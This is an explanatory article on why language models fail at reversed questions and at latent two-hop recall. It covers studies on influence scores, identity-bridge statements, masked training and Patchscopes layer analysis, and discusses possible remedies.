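For facts stated with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training data. The random name is a good control because fine-tuning makes all the names more familiar. They trained three models of each of four sizes, and none of the twelve differences was statistically significant. In eleven of the twelve models, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one.

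A small GPT-3 model still scored 0% on reversed questions when the training text was expanded to 100 facts per group, with 100 wordings of each. Allen-Zhu and Li showed with their biographies that varied wordings can teach a model to link a fact to a person's name. In this experiment, however, every wording kept the same order. According to Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li also found a complete failure on reversed questions in models trained from scratch, so fine-tuning is not the reason.

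The third group, whose facts appeared in both orders, did not help with the other facts either. By contrast, the varied biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li's "celebrities" made it possible to answer questions about other people who had only one biography each.

### Celebrities' parents and newer models

To test for the reversal curse on real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it ten times for a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

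The two percentages have different denominators. The second question used only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so on those pairs the comparison is between 100% and 33%. This selection favours the first direction. GPT-4's privacy training may also have made it less likely to answer. The Llama-1 base models had no such training and were still much better at naming the parent than the child, but they were tested on the pairs that GPT-4 had supplied.

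Fame is another complication, because a celebrity's name appears in far more text than a parent's. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer therefore starts from a name that rarely appears in the model's training data. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the parent's name seldom comes first in that data, but they could not check this and call their conclusions tentative.

More recent models answer many reversed questions correctly, but a gap remains. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia passages. A direct question asked for the entity that came later in the passage, and a reverse question asked for the one that came first. For example, one passage mentioned Oasis and then the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first gig, and the reverse question asked which band played its first gig there. A fact counted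 as recalled only if the model usually answered both kinds of question correctly. Without reasoning first, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts, and reverse questions were harder for the models than direct ones. The tested models date from 2025, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

A correct answer to a reverse question does not show that a model can reverse facts, because another page in its training data may have mentioned the club before the band. Berglund and colleagues had already suggested that large corpora could hide the reversal curse in this way. Reverse accuracy on such facts therefore reflects both training text in the other order and any real transfer.

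Calderon and colleagues argue that the models have stored the facts they fail to recall. In multiple-choice tests, the models were no worse at reverse questions than at direct ones. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they could complete in the original passage but couldn't recall without reasoning. The gains were especially large for reverse questions.

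Both findings fit their view, but they also fit a simpler one in which the model has learned only the forward direction, from band to club. In a multiple-choice test, the candidates are in the prompt, so a model could recall where each band played its first gig and choose the one that played at the Boardwalk. While thinking, it could suggest candidates itself and check them the same way.

### Influence scores and word order

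Grosse and colleagues found matching evidence in pretrained models. They measured how much training passages influenced the models' prediction of the last two words in "The first President of the United States was George Washington". In the most influential passages, a phrase similar to "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name. In the larger models, this held even though the passages differed a lot in wording.

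The pattern could simply reflect how people usually write about Washington. Grosse and colleagues therefore wrote artificial training sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored these instead:

- Rewordings had consistently high scores as long as they kept the meaning and the name came last.
- Without the name, the score fell almost to zero.
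- With the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the score was much lower, though not zero.
- With the name first and the words about the presidency deleted, the score was essentially the same as in the previous case.

The last comparison shows why the reversed sentence still has some influence. That sentence makes the name "Zorald Pfaff" more probable in any context, but it doesn't help the model recall who was president. The same pattern appeared with an invented substance, "gleem", composed of "hydrogenium and oxium".

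Order also mattered for translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one training text scored 0.116 in Grosse and colleagues' largest model when each English sentence came before its translation. It scored 0.030 when the Mandarin came first, and the Mandarin sentences alone scored 0.020. Reversing the order therefore reduced the score about fourfold, while Grosse and colleagues describe the usual drop as at least tenfold. But most of the remaining 0.030 seems to come from the Mandarin alone, and if 0.020 is subtracted from both scores, the drop is close to tenfold.

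These scores complement the fine-tuning experiments because they concern realistic pretraining. But they estimate only small changes around the finished weights, and Grosse and colleagues warn that during actual training, a model might generalize a fact from one word order to another in ways that influence functions don't capture.

### What next-word training rewards

The reason for the asymmetry starts with the loss. Let A stand for "Ilse Varn" and B for "Tolmin". If one ignores the words in between, the loss on document 1 has two parts:

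$$-\log P(A) \;-\; \log P(B \mid A).$$

1. At the start of the sentence, the model has to predict "Ilse Varn" with nothing before it. Training makes the name a little more probable as an opening.
2. After "Ilse Varn was born in", the model has to predict "Tolmin". Training makes the town more probable after her name.
3. The sentence then ends. At no point does the model have to predict "Ilse Varn" after reading "Tolmin", so no part of the loss rewards $P(A \mid B)$.

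A network computes its prediction for each prompt separately, and nothing in training forces these predictions to obey Bayes' rule, which relates the two directions by $P(A \mid B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)/P(B)$. A reversed question is also worded differently from document 1.

A better learner might still benefit from document 1. People often state the same fact in both directions, so a text that says "A is B" makes it more likely that another says "B is A". Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse a failure of meta-learning, because the model doesn't learn this pattern and apply it to new facts.

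Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network's lower layers process the words the model has already read, and its upper layers work out the exact words it will predict. Training on document 1 changes how the lower layers represent "Ilse Varn", so that the upper layers produce "Tolmin". The reversed question needs the lower layers' representation of "Tolmin" to make the upper layers produce "Ilse Varn", which involves different weights. This explanation is a hypothesis, but in a small enough model the missing weights can be calculated.

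### Two couples in a one-layer model

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a transformer with a single layer. Its prompt has two symbols, a person and a relation, and its answer is a person. The analysis fixes the attention so that both symbols count equally. What remains to learn amounts to one table $W$, with a row for every answer and a column for every symbol in the prompt. The score of answer $y$ for person $s$ and relation $r$ is

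$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(W_{y,s} + W_{y,r}).$$

The column for "wife" is the column for "husband" with every sign reversed, so the model encodes from the start that the two relations are opposites.

Suppose the training data contains two facts: Alice's husband is Bob, and Carol's husband is Dan. Many tables would give the right answers. As training continues, the numbers keep growing, but their proportions approach those of the table with the smallest nuclear norm that keeps every correct answer a fixed margin ahead. The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values, and it is small for tables built from few independent patterns. For two couples, the constants in Ma and colleagues' proof give these values, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions:

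| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The scores for Alice's husband are the sum of the "Alice" and "husband" columns, leaving out the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the ranking. Bob gets 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else gets −3, so the model answers correctly. The scores for Bob's wife are the "Bob" column minus the "husband" column. Alice and Carol both get 2, while Bob and Dan get −2, so the model has learned that the answer is one of the wives but doesn't rank Alice above Carol.

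The four numbers that could break the tie are in the rows for Alice and Carol and the columns for Bob and Dan. They are all zero because no training prompt contains Bob or Dan. Nonzero values there would make the table more complicated without improving any training answer.

### Statements that say nothing new

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues add what they call an identity bridge, which consists of statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but in the one-layer model they change which table is simplest.

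The reason is easiest to see in the differences between the two couples. Let $f$ be how much more the symbol "Alice" supports the answer Alice than the answer Carol. Define $l$ in the same way for Alice's support for Bob over Dan, $m$ for Bob's support for Bob over Dan, and $g$ for Bob's support for Alice over Carol. The model needs $g$ to answer the reversed question. The couples' facts require $l$ to be at least 1, and the identity statements require the same of $f$ and $m$. This part of the table contributes

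$$\sqrt{f^2+g^2+l^2+m^2+2\,|fm-gl|}$$

to the nuclear norm. If $f$, $l$ and $m$ are all 1, the contribution is √5, about 2.24, for $g=0$, and exactly 2 for $g=1$. Filling in the missing link therefore makes this part simpler. The rest of the table pulls $g$ down again, but Ma and colleagues prove that it ends above zero, so the model gets the reversed question right.

The proof depends on strong assumptions, such as one symbol per name and exactly opposite relations. Ma and colleagues tested the idea in practice by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. When trained on the husband facts alone, the model got about 0% of the reversed questions right. Adding identity statements raised this to about 50%, and results for parents and children were similar.

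The wording of the statements mattered a lot. The plain "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in the Llama model, which required both "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". If the model already treats "Alice's husband" much like "Bob", the wife statement comes close to teaching it who Bob's wife is. Repeating each husband fact six times gave the best results.

The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, for example answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. With this method, a model can recall reversed facts that don't appear in its training text, but the method is far from a general solution.

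### Remedies that make the model predict the first name

A more direct remedy is to add training text in the missing order, either by restating facts or by rearranging the words of existing sentences. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that this can work, but may distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases. When it works, the model has been trained on the same prediction it is tested on, so its success doesn't show that it reversed the facts by itself.

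Masked training keeps the text in its original order but hides some words, which the model learns to predict from the words on both sides. If it hides the name in document 1, the model has to predict "Ilse Varn" from "was born in Tolmin". Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words over several steps, learn in a similar way. A left-to-right model can get comparable training if each sentence comes after a copy of itself with some words blanked out.

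Coda-Forno and colleagues tested these methods on invented facts. Their training data gave many facts in both directions but the test facts only in the forward direction. With ordinary next-word training, accuracy on the reversed test questions was near 0%. The table shows the results for the other methods. The "source" is the entity that comes first in the training sentence, such as Ilse Varn in document 1.

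| Test facts | Masked model | Left-to-right model with masked copies | Source never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the training still hid relations and second entities but never the source, and accuracy fell to zero on all three sets. The model therefore has to predict the source at some point in training, and practice in filling other blanks is not enough. On the abstract symbols, the masked model needed practice with both entities, because hiding only the source did not reliably work.

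The two methods are hard to compare in the lower rows because the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the left-to-right model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The drop to zero doesn't depend on this comparison.

### One fact or two separate entries

Even when a remedy succeeds, the model may not hold a single fact about Ilse Varn and Tolmin that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of such shared facts in their models. They compared the hidden states from which a model produces its answer in each direction, and the state for the reversed fact stayed far from the state for the forward fact.

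The states for a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be related if the same step always led from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for this by training a linear classifier to distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the differences between other pairs of facts. For the left-to-right model with masked copies, the classifier could not tell a step to the reverse from a step to an unrelated fact. For the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models behave as if they store the two directions as separate entries.

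This evidence has limits. The two states have to produce different names, so some distance between them is unavoidable. The distances and the classifier also seem to conflict on which model groups facts more strongly by source. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated, non-linear link could exist.

A theory of masked diffusion models seems at first to support the single fact. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that masking alone doesn't explain these models' success. Masked training on document 1 teaches the model to fill a blank before "Tolmin", while a reversed question puts the blank after it. In their one-layer model, the support that a visible word B gives to answer A in a blank is

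$$\alpha \cdot Y_{A,B}.$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of the two words' positions. The attention weight $\alpha$ depends on those positions and determines how much $Y_{A,B}$ contributes to the prediction at the blank. A training step on "[blank] is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the question "B is [blank]" uses the same number. Jeon and colleagues prove, under statistical assumptions they call idealised, that the attention scores for the two orders tend to rise and fall together. They also found signs of this mechanism in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

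In this theory, however, the two word orders that share a number both use B to predict A. Using A to predict B depends on another number, $Y_{B,A}$. Masked training can increase both numbers because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other. The theory explains why training on one word order carries over to a new one, but it still has a separate number for each direction of recall, much as Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded.

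Ma and colleagues' result comes closest to showing a link between the directions, because learning about husbands helps to fill in the entry for wives. But the entry for wives is still a separate number that can stay at zero. A stronger test would be to take a model that reliably recalls facts in reverse and teach it that Ilse Varn was born in a different town, without masking and using only sentences that start with her name. If the model held a single fact for both directions, its answer to "Who was born in Tolmin?" should change too. In ordinary left-to-right models, changes made with an editing method cited by Berglund and colleagues did not carry over to the other direction.

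### A supporting document with no useful effect

Document 1 supports the answer "Ilse Varn" to the reversed question as well as it supports "Tolmin" to the original one. BM25 ignores word order, so it would rank document 1 first for both questions. But if the model can't answer the reversed question, it didn't learn to do so from document 1, and a reader relying on BM25 would identify a source for an answer the model can't give.

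An influence method would be right to rank document 1 low in this case, but a test that counts only supporting documents as correct would again score this as an error.

Document 1 may still have some effect on the reversed answer, for the same reason as the reversed sentence about Zorald Pfaff. It is the only document that contains Ilse Varn's name, so without it the model would be even less likely to produce that name after any prompt. Document 1 is therefore influential by the definition used here, even if the model has learned no link from Tolmin to her.

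A changed copy of document 1 can separate the two effects. If "Ilse Varn was a glassmaker" influenced the reversed answer about as much as document 1 did, then document 1 would be contributing only the name. A higher score for document 1 would suggest that its statement about Tolmin also matters. Training on each version, as in the one-step test of Chang and colleagues, could check this.

### When the model answers the reversed question

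If a model does answer "Ilse Varn" when asked who was born in Tolmin, the answer could have several causes, each of which needs a different check.

- Another text may give the fact in the other order, such as "Tolmin was the birthplace of Ilse Varn". Both orders can even appear in one document, which might introduce Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space and later begin a sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". The check is to delete only the passages where the town comes before the person and train again. The filter of Sindlinger and colleagues deletes both orders, so its results can't answer this question.
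- The model may have guessed a familiar Slovenian name. In that case, it should also name Ilse Varn when asked about an invented Slovenian town.
- The model may have started from candidate names and checked each of them in the forward direction. This would explain success in multiple-choice tests or with thinking, so the check is to ask an open question with thinking turned off.
- Training may have carried the fact over to the other direction, through masked training or something like the identity statements. The way to test this is to teach the model invented facts in one order only, then see whether the correct name becomes more probable than other names from the same text.

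In the last case, some of the influential documents could appear unrelated to the question. Ma and colleagues' model learned who Bob's wife was only when its training also included the sentence "The name of Bob is Bob." A search for supporting documents would find the sentence about Alice's husband but miss this one.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial models. They can test for guessing and turn off thinking, but they can't tell whether GPT-5 answered a particular reversed question because its training data stated the fact in that direction.

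## Answers composed from two facts in separate documents

The answer to "In which country was Ilse Varn born?" follows only from documents 1 and 2 together: she was born in Tolmin, and Tolmin is in Slovenia. Her country of birth is a **composed fact**, one that follows from two others. Tolmin is the **bridge entity**, which links the two facts and is not named in the question. Below, the "first fact" links the subject to the bridge (Ilse Varn to Tolmin), and the "second fact" links the bridge to the answer (Tolmin to Slovenia).

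A model that can write before answering can split the question into two easy ones. Once it has written "Ilse Varn was born in Tolmin", it only has to recall where Tolmin is. Researchers call this written reasoning chain-of-thought. In **latent two-hop recall**, the model answers without writing out the intermediate step, so it has to find the bridge (Tolmin) and use it inside its layers. Researchers test this by instructing the model to answer immediately or by turning off its reasoning mode.

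### Shortcuts that look like composition

A model can give the right answer to a two-hop question without combining anything, in at least three ways:

- **The corpus states the composed fact.** If a museum catalogue mentions "the Slovenian-born glassmaker Ilse Varn", the model can recall the country like any other fact.
- **The subject and the answer appear together.** A report on an exhibition of Varn's glass in Slovenia doesn't say where she was born, but it can still link her name to the country.
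- **The answer is the most common one of its type.** A model that answers "Yoko Ono" whenever someone asks for a performer's spouse will be right about the performer of "Imagine", whoever it thinks that is.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for such shortcuts in 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata. They gave each model two incomplete versions of every question, one without the subject ("The spouse of the performer is") and one without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They dropped a question for any model that answered either version correctly. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The share is probably higher among questions the models could answer, because the total includes many they got wrong.

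This check covers only the model's behaviour. A model that had memorised the museum catalogue might need both the name and the word "born" to recall the country, and the question would then pass. Karmim and colleagues point out that the filter doesn't control for co-occurrence in the pretraining data. To rule out shortcuts, researchers therefore also have to search the corpus and keep a question only if no training document names both its subject and its answer. This search can miss mentions that use a pronoun or nickname, and outsiders can't run it on the training data of most commercial models.

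In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) conclude from earlier work that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on questions about real facts. They consider searches of corpora this large too unreliable to support strong conclusions, so they used invented facts instead.

### Two invented facts from separate documents

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of two facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models on question-and-answer pairs about these facts, with 30 wordings of each. So that the models could learn to combine facts, the training data for 450 of the chains also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and step by step. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single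 facts in training, always in separate documents, and were then tested on the two-hop questions.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the loss on the correct answers. It was nearly the same as the loss on answers shuffled between questions, so training had made the right city hardly more probable than a wrong one. Berglund and colleagues had found the same with names in their reversal experiments.

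The order of a transformer's layers is one possible reason for the near-zero accuracy. A transformer runs through its layers once, from first to last, so if it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, it identifies the entity that links them too late to look up the answer. But if facts were spread across layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so layer order can't be the only reason. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of the Llama model and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed to combine them.

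They also added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally when it reached the end of "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the chains in its training data but not for new ones.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

The Llama model did answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts of a chain were in the same fine-tuning document. It also answered some without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with the facts of ten other chains.

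Balesni and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an explanation for why it matters whether the two facts share a document. Suppose a single document reads, "Ilse Varn was born in Tolmin. Tolmin is in Slovenia." When the model predicts "Slovenia", her name is still in its context, so training can link the name directly to the country. If the two sentences are in separate documents, the name and the country are never in the same context. Balesni and colleagues add that the answer would have to come after the subject in the document, because of the reversal curse.

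If they are right, a model that succeeds when both facts share a document may only be using the second shortcut, an association between subject and answer. Balesni and colleagues count this success as latent reasoning, but their results fit either explanation. The combined text would also be a supporting document for Ilse Varn's country of birth, since it entails that fact by itself. Whether a composed fact has a supporting document can therefore depend on whether the two facts appear on the same web page.

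A model may fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt and it doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights. *Physics of Language Models, Part 4.2* (2025) tested this with models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights pretrained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years and three other people, each described as born in the same year as one of the first three. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The transformers with 8 billion weights came closest, at about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had no instruction training, and because the prompt contained all the facts, the test didn't measure how well models combine facts from their weights.

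### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues next combined an invented first fact with a real second fact. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small datasets of about 20 facts each, linking invented people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had to use what it learned in pretraining to answer questions about Scala, such as who created it.

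After fine-tuning, the model recalled over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second facts. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented. If it knew the second fact for every question it answered correctly, it combined about three in ten of the pairs in which it knew both facts.

This is good evidence of latent two-hop recall, because no pretraining document could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala. A model could guess from Hassan-Virtanen's name that she was born in Finland, which is another invented fact about her, but it could not guess a programming language from her name.

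Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. However, they tested only cases where the first fact was invented and the second was real. In the reverse case, a model might be asked a question about the performer of "Imagine" whose answer depends on an invented fact about John Lennon. Later experiments suggest that this would be harder.

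### Finding the bridge early enough

Biran and colleagues investigated where in a model the two steps happen. They used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state from the question into a second prompt that asks the model to describe an entity. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the copied state contained information about him.

They looked for the bridge at the last token of the subject ("Imagine") and for the answer at the last token of the question. For questions the model answered correctly, the table shows the average layer at which each first appeared.

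| Model | Number of layers | Bridge appears | Answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge came first. Biran and colleagues infer the following sequence for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is":

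1. The early layers work out at "Imagine" that the performer is John Lennon.
2. This information moves to the end of the question.
3. The later layers find his spouse there.

The sequence may also explain why a model can have learned both facts and still answer incorrectly. The layers that could look up John Lennon's spouse may have already run by the time the model identifies him.

Biran and colleagues tested questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue from there, so it could use the earlier layers again. In up to 66% of these cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure overstates how useful the method would be in practice, because they chose the best layers for each question already knowing the answer, but it does show that the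 model often had the information it needed.

Other evidence for the explanation is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average when the answer was wrong, but the difference was often small. Patchscopes also failed to find the bridge at the subject in 25% to 54% of the correctly answered questions. The method may have missed it, or the model may have used a shortcut that the filter didn't catch.

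The order in which the bridge and the answer appear is less clear for longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine two to four real facts. For two-hop questions, they also found the bridge in earlier layers than the answer. But for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer could be read at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity could be read at the subject only from layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. The early answer could also come from a shortcut.

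### Storing the second fact twice

If the model looks up the second fact only in its later layers, it may need another copy of that fact there. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by estimating how much information models have to store. They compared three schemes for answering a question such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?":

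- **Separate memorisation** stores the answer to every two-hop question, $h(\text{Bob}, \text{mother}, \text{boss})$.
- **Two copies** stores every fact once in a function $f_1$ for the first step and again in a function $f_2$ for the second, giving $f_2(f_1(\text{Bob}, \text{mother}), \text{boss})$.
- **One reused copy** applies the same function twice, $f(f(\text{Bob}, \text{mother}), \text{boss})$.

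With $N$ people and $R$ relations between them, there are $NR$ single facts. Picking one person out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so one copy of all the facts takes $NR\log_2 N$ bits and two copies take twice that. Memorising every two-fact answer separately takes $NR^2\log_2 N$ bits, because each person has a separate answer for every pair of relations.

The schemes also differ in which new questions a model should be able to answer. The table gives these predictions, along with the storage each scheme needs for 1,000 people and 17 relations. "Practised" means the training data used the fact in two-hop questions, in the same position as in the test question. In both prediction columns, the model has also seen every fact as a single question.

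| Scheme | Storage | New pairing of practised facts | Pairing with an unpractised fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memorisation | 2.9 million bits | Fails | Fails |
| Two copies | 340,000 bits | Succeeds | Fails |
| One reused copy | 170,000 bits | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Storing one copy of each fact and reusing it is the most efficient scheme, but a transformer can't return to its earlier layers in the middle of a prediction. Writing out the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, lets the model use those layers again, because it runs through all its layers for the next word.

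Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million weights, on up to 250,000 invented people. From each model's losses, they calculated how much information it would have to hold under each scheme, then compared that with the limit of about 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li had found for well-trained models. The two-copy scheme fitted that limit much better than the alternatives. When the models wrote out the bridge, the results suggested that they had learned each fact only once. In tests on new questions, the models succeeded and failed as the two-copy scheme predicts.

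Johnston and colleagues don't regard the storage estimates as conclusive. To compare the schemes, they had to assume the limit of 2 bits per weight, but their own models reached only about 1.6 bits on single facts. They also trained classifiers to find the bridge in the models' hidden states, but these failed. Some very small models ended up memorising each two-hop answer separately, although composing facts would have worked better.

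On this account, a model would have to store the fact from document 2 in two places. It would use one copy to answer "Where is Tolmin?" and the other, in later layers, to retrieve the country after earlier layers have identified Tolmin as Ilse Varn's birthplace. Training on document 2 may create only the first copy.

### Practice with the second fact

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, show that practice with the second fact matters most. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about abstract symbols. The model saw every single fact, but two-hop questions in its training data used only some of them. The test questions were all new combinations:

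| First fact practised | Second fact practised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement, even later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The second row doesn't quite fit the two-copy scheme, which predicts failure if either fact is unpractised. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain this result using the hidden state that represents the bridge at layer 5. They replaced this state with one from a different fact that ends in the same entity. Early in training, the model usually answered wrongly after the swap, but later it usually still answered correctly. The model had therefore come to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, so an unpractised first fact could supply a usable bridge.

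The second fact is harder because training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look anything up. When the model answers "Where is Tolmin?", the lower layers find "Slovenia" by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked this by using a linear formula to predict the last layer's hidden state from layer 5's. The formula was almost exact for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive "Tolmin" and have to find the country, but they have learned to do this only for facts they have practised looking up.

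Two remedies support this explanation. Training the upper layers further on single facts, with hidden states as input instead of words, greatly improved the model's accuracy on second facts it had not practised. The model also succeeded on all four kinds of question when its upper and lower halves shared weights and it passed its output through them a second time. This design is close to the scheme with one reused copy, which an ordinary transformer can't implement.

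Karmim and colleagues found the same failure with ordinary sentences. They gave each of their 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy, so they could ask for the birthday of someone's friend. The training text combined two facts for only some of these people, and nobody in this group was a friend or enemy of anyone outside it. The others had only their own biographies, so none of their facts had appeared in training as either the first or the second fact in a combination.

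The researchers tried nine kinds of added text. Eight combined two facts, and one only restated single facts as triples. Accuracy on two-hop questions about the second group was 1% to 2% every time, which is chance, although accuracy on single facts reached 89% with combined text and 97% with the single triples. For people in the first group, the result depended on the kind of text:

- When the text always named the bridge, as in a sentence that names someone's friend and then gives the friend's birthday, accuracy was 2%.
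- When the text left out the bridge, accuracy was 54% with ordinary sentences and 71% with facts written as triples.
- A mixture of text with and without the bridge, in both sentences and triples, gave the highest accuracy, 76%.

Some of these successes could be ordinary recall, because text that leaves out the bridge may state the composed fact directly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions, which the combined text did not cover, stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone.

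### Real facts in larger models

Large models do much better on real facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning turned off. The questions linked up to six Wikidata facts, for example "In what year was the director of Jaws born?". Each model was tested only on chains of facts where it could answer a separate question about each fact. The paper also excluded chains where Wikidata linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or where an earlier entity's name contained a later one.

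From memory, the models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions, but at most 12% of those with four or more facts. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, along with 16 unrelated chains, all the models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. So the models understand two-hop questions even when they can't answer them from memory. A prompt that contains the facts also names the bridge, so the model can find the second fact by looking for the same name.

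The models did not always succeed when the facts were in the prompt. In another test, the prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could nearly always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time.

The figures of 37% to 64% may overstate how often the models combined facts from memory. Wikidata has no direct link between "Jaws" and the year Steven Spielberg was born, but many web pages mention both. Detkov and colleagues did not search the training data for such pages.

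Results from Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions can greatly affect accuracy. Among MQuAKE questions for which Llama 3 8B knew every fact, it answered 59% of those with two facts and 41% of those with four. Its score on four-fact questions was over three times that of the newer, larger models in ImplicitHop. This is probably because MQuAKE has more shortcuts, not because Llama 3 8B is better at such questions, though the two studies also word their questions differently.

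### Why invented facts fail more often

Shortcuts probably account for only some of the difference between real and invented facts. Balesni and colleagues' model combined some invented first facts with real second facts, and it could not have memorised the composed answers in those cases.

Earlier training on the second fact in many contexts would explain this result. Real entities such as Scala or Finland appear in a great many documents, many of which refer to them indirectly or combine facts about them with facts about other things. A model may therefore learn to look up the creator of Scala in its later layers as well as its earlier ones. The invented first fact then only has to lead to Scala, as in the second row of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' results. When both facts were invented, the model had never been trained to use the second one in a two-hop question. This explanation draws on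 separate experiments, and nobody has tested it on a real pretraining corpus. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference between their two results.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that models were worse at combining two facts when they had learned the first through fine-tuning. Shi taught three models with 7 to 8 billion weights new facts about entities they already knew, for example that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of questions that combined one with a second fact, such as who the person's head of state is. With the original facts, they correctly answered 51% to 54% of the same chains. In 25% to 56% of their errors on the new chains, the models gave the bridge (the entity linking the two facts) as the answer, for example naming Japan as the head of state.

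Shi compared hidden states to find the cause. After fine-tuning, the state for "the country she is a citizen of" was still usually closer to that of her old country than to that of Japan. Fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Japan" at the end of a sentence, but had hardly changed the middle layers, where the second step begins to use the bridge. Balesni and colleagues had similarly suspected that a bridge learned as an output may not work as an input.

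Replacing this state with the one the original model produces when it reads "Japan" raised one model's accuracy on fill-in questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. The other two models improved less. Shi then added a training objective that makes the two states similar. This raised accuracy to 62–71%, above the models' accuracy on their original facts, even though the training data contained no two-hop questions.

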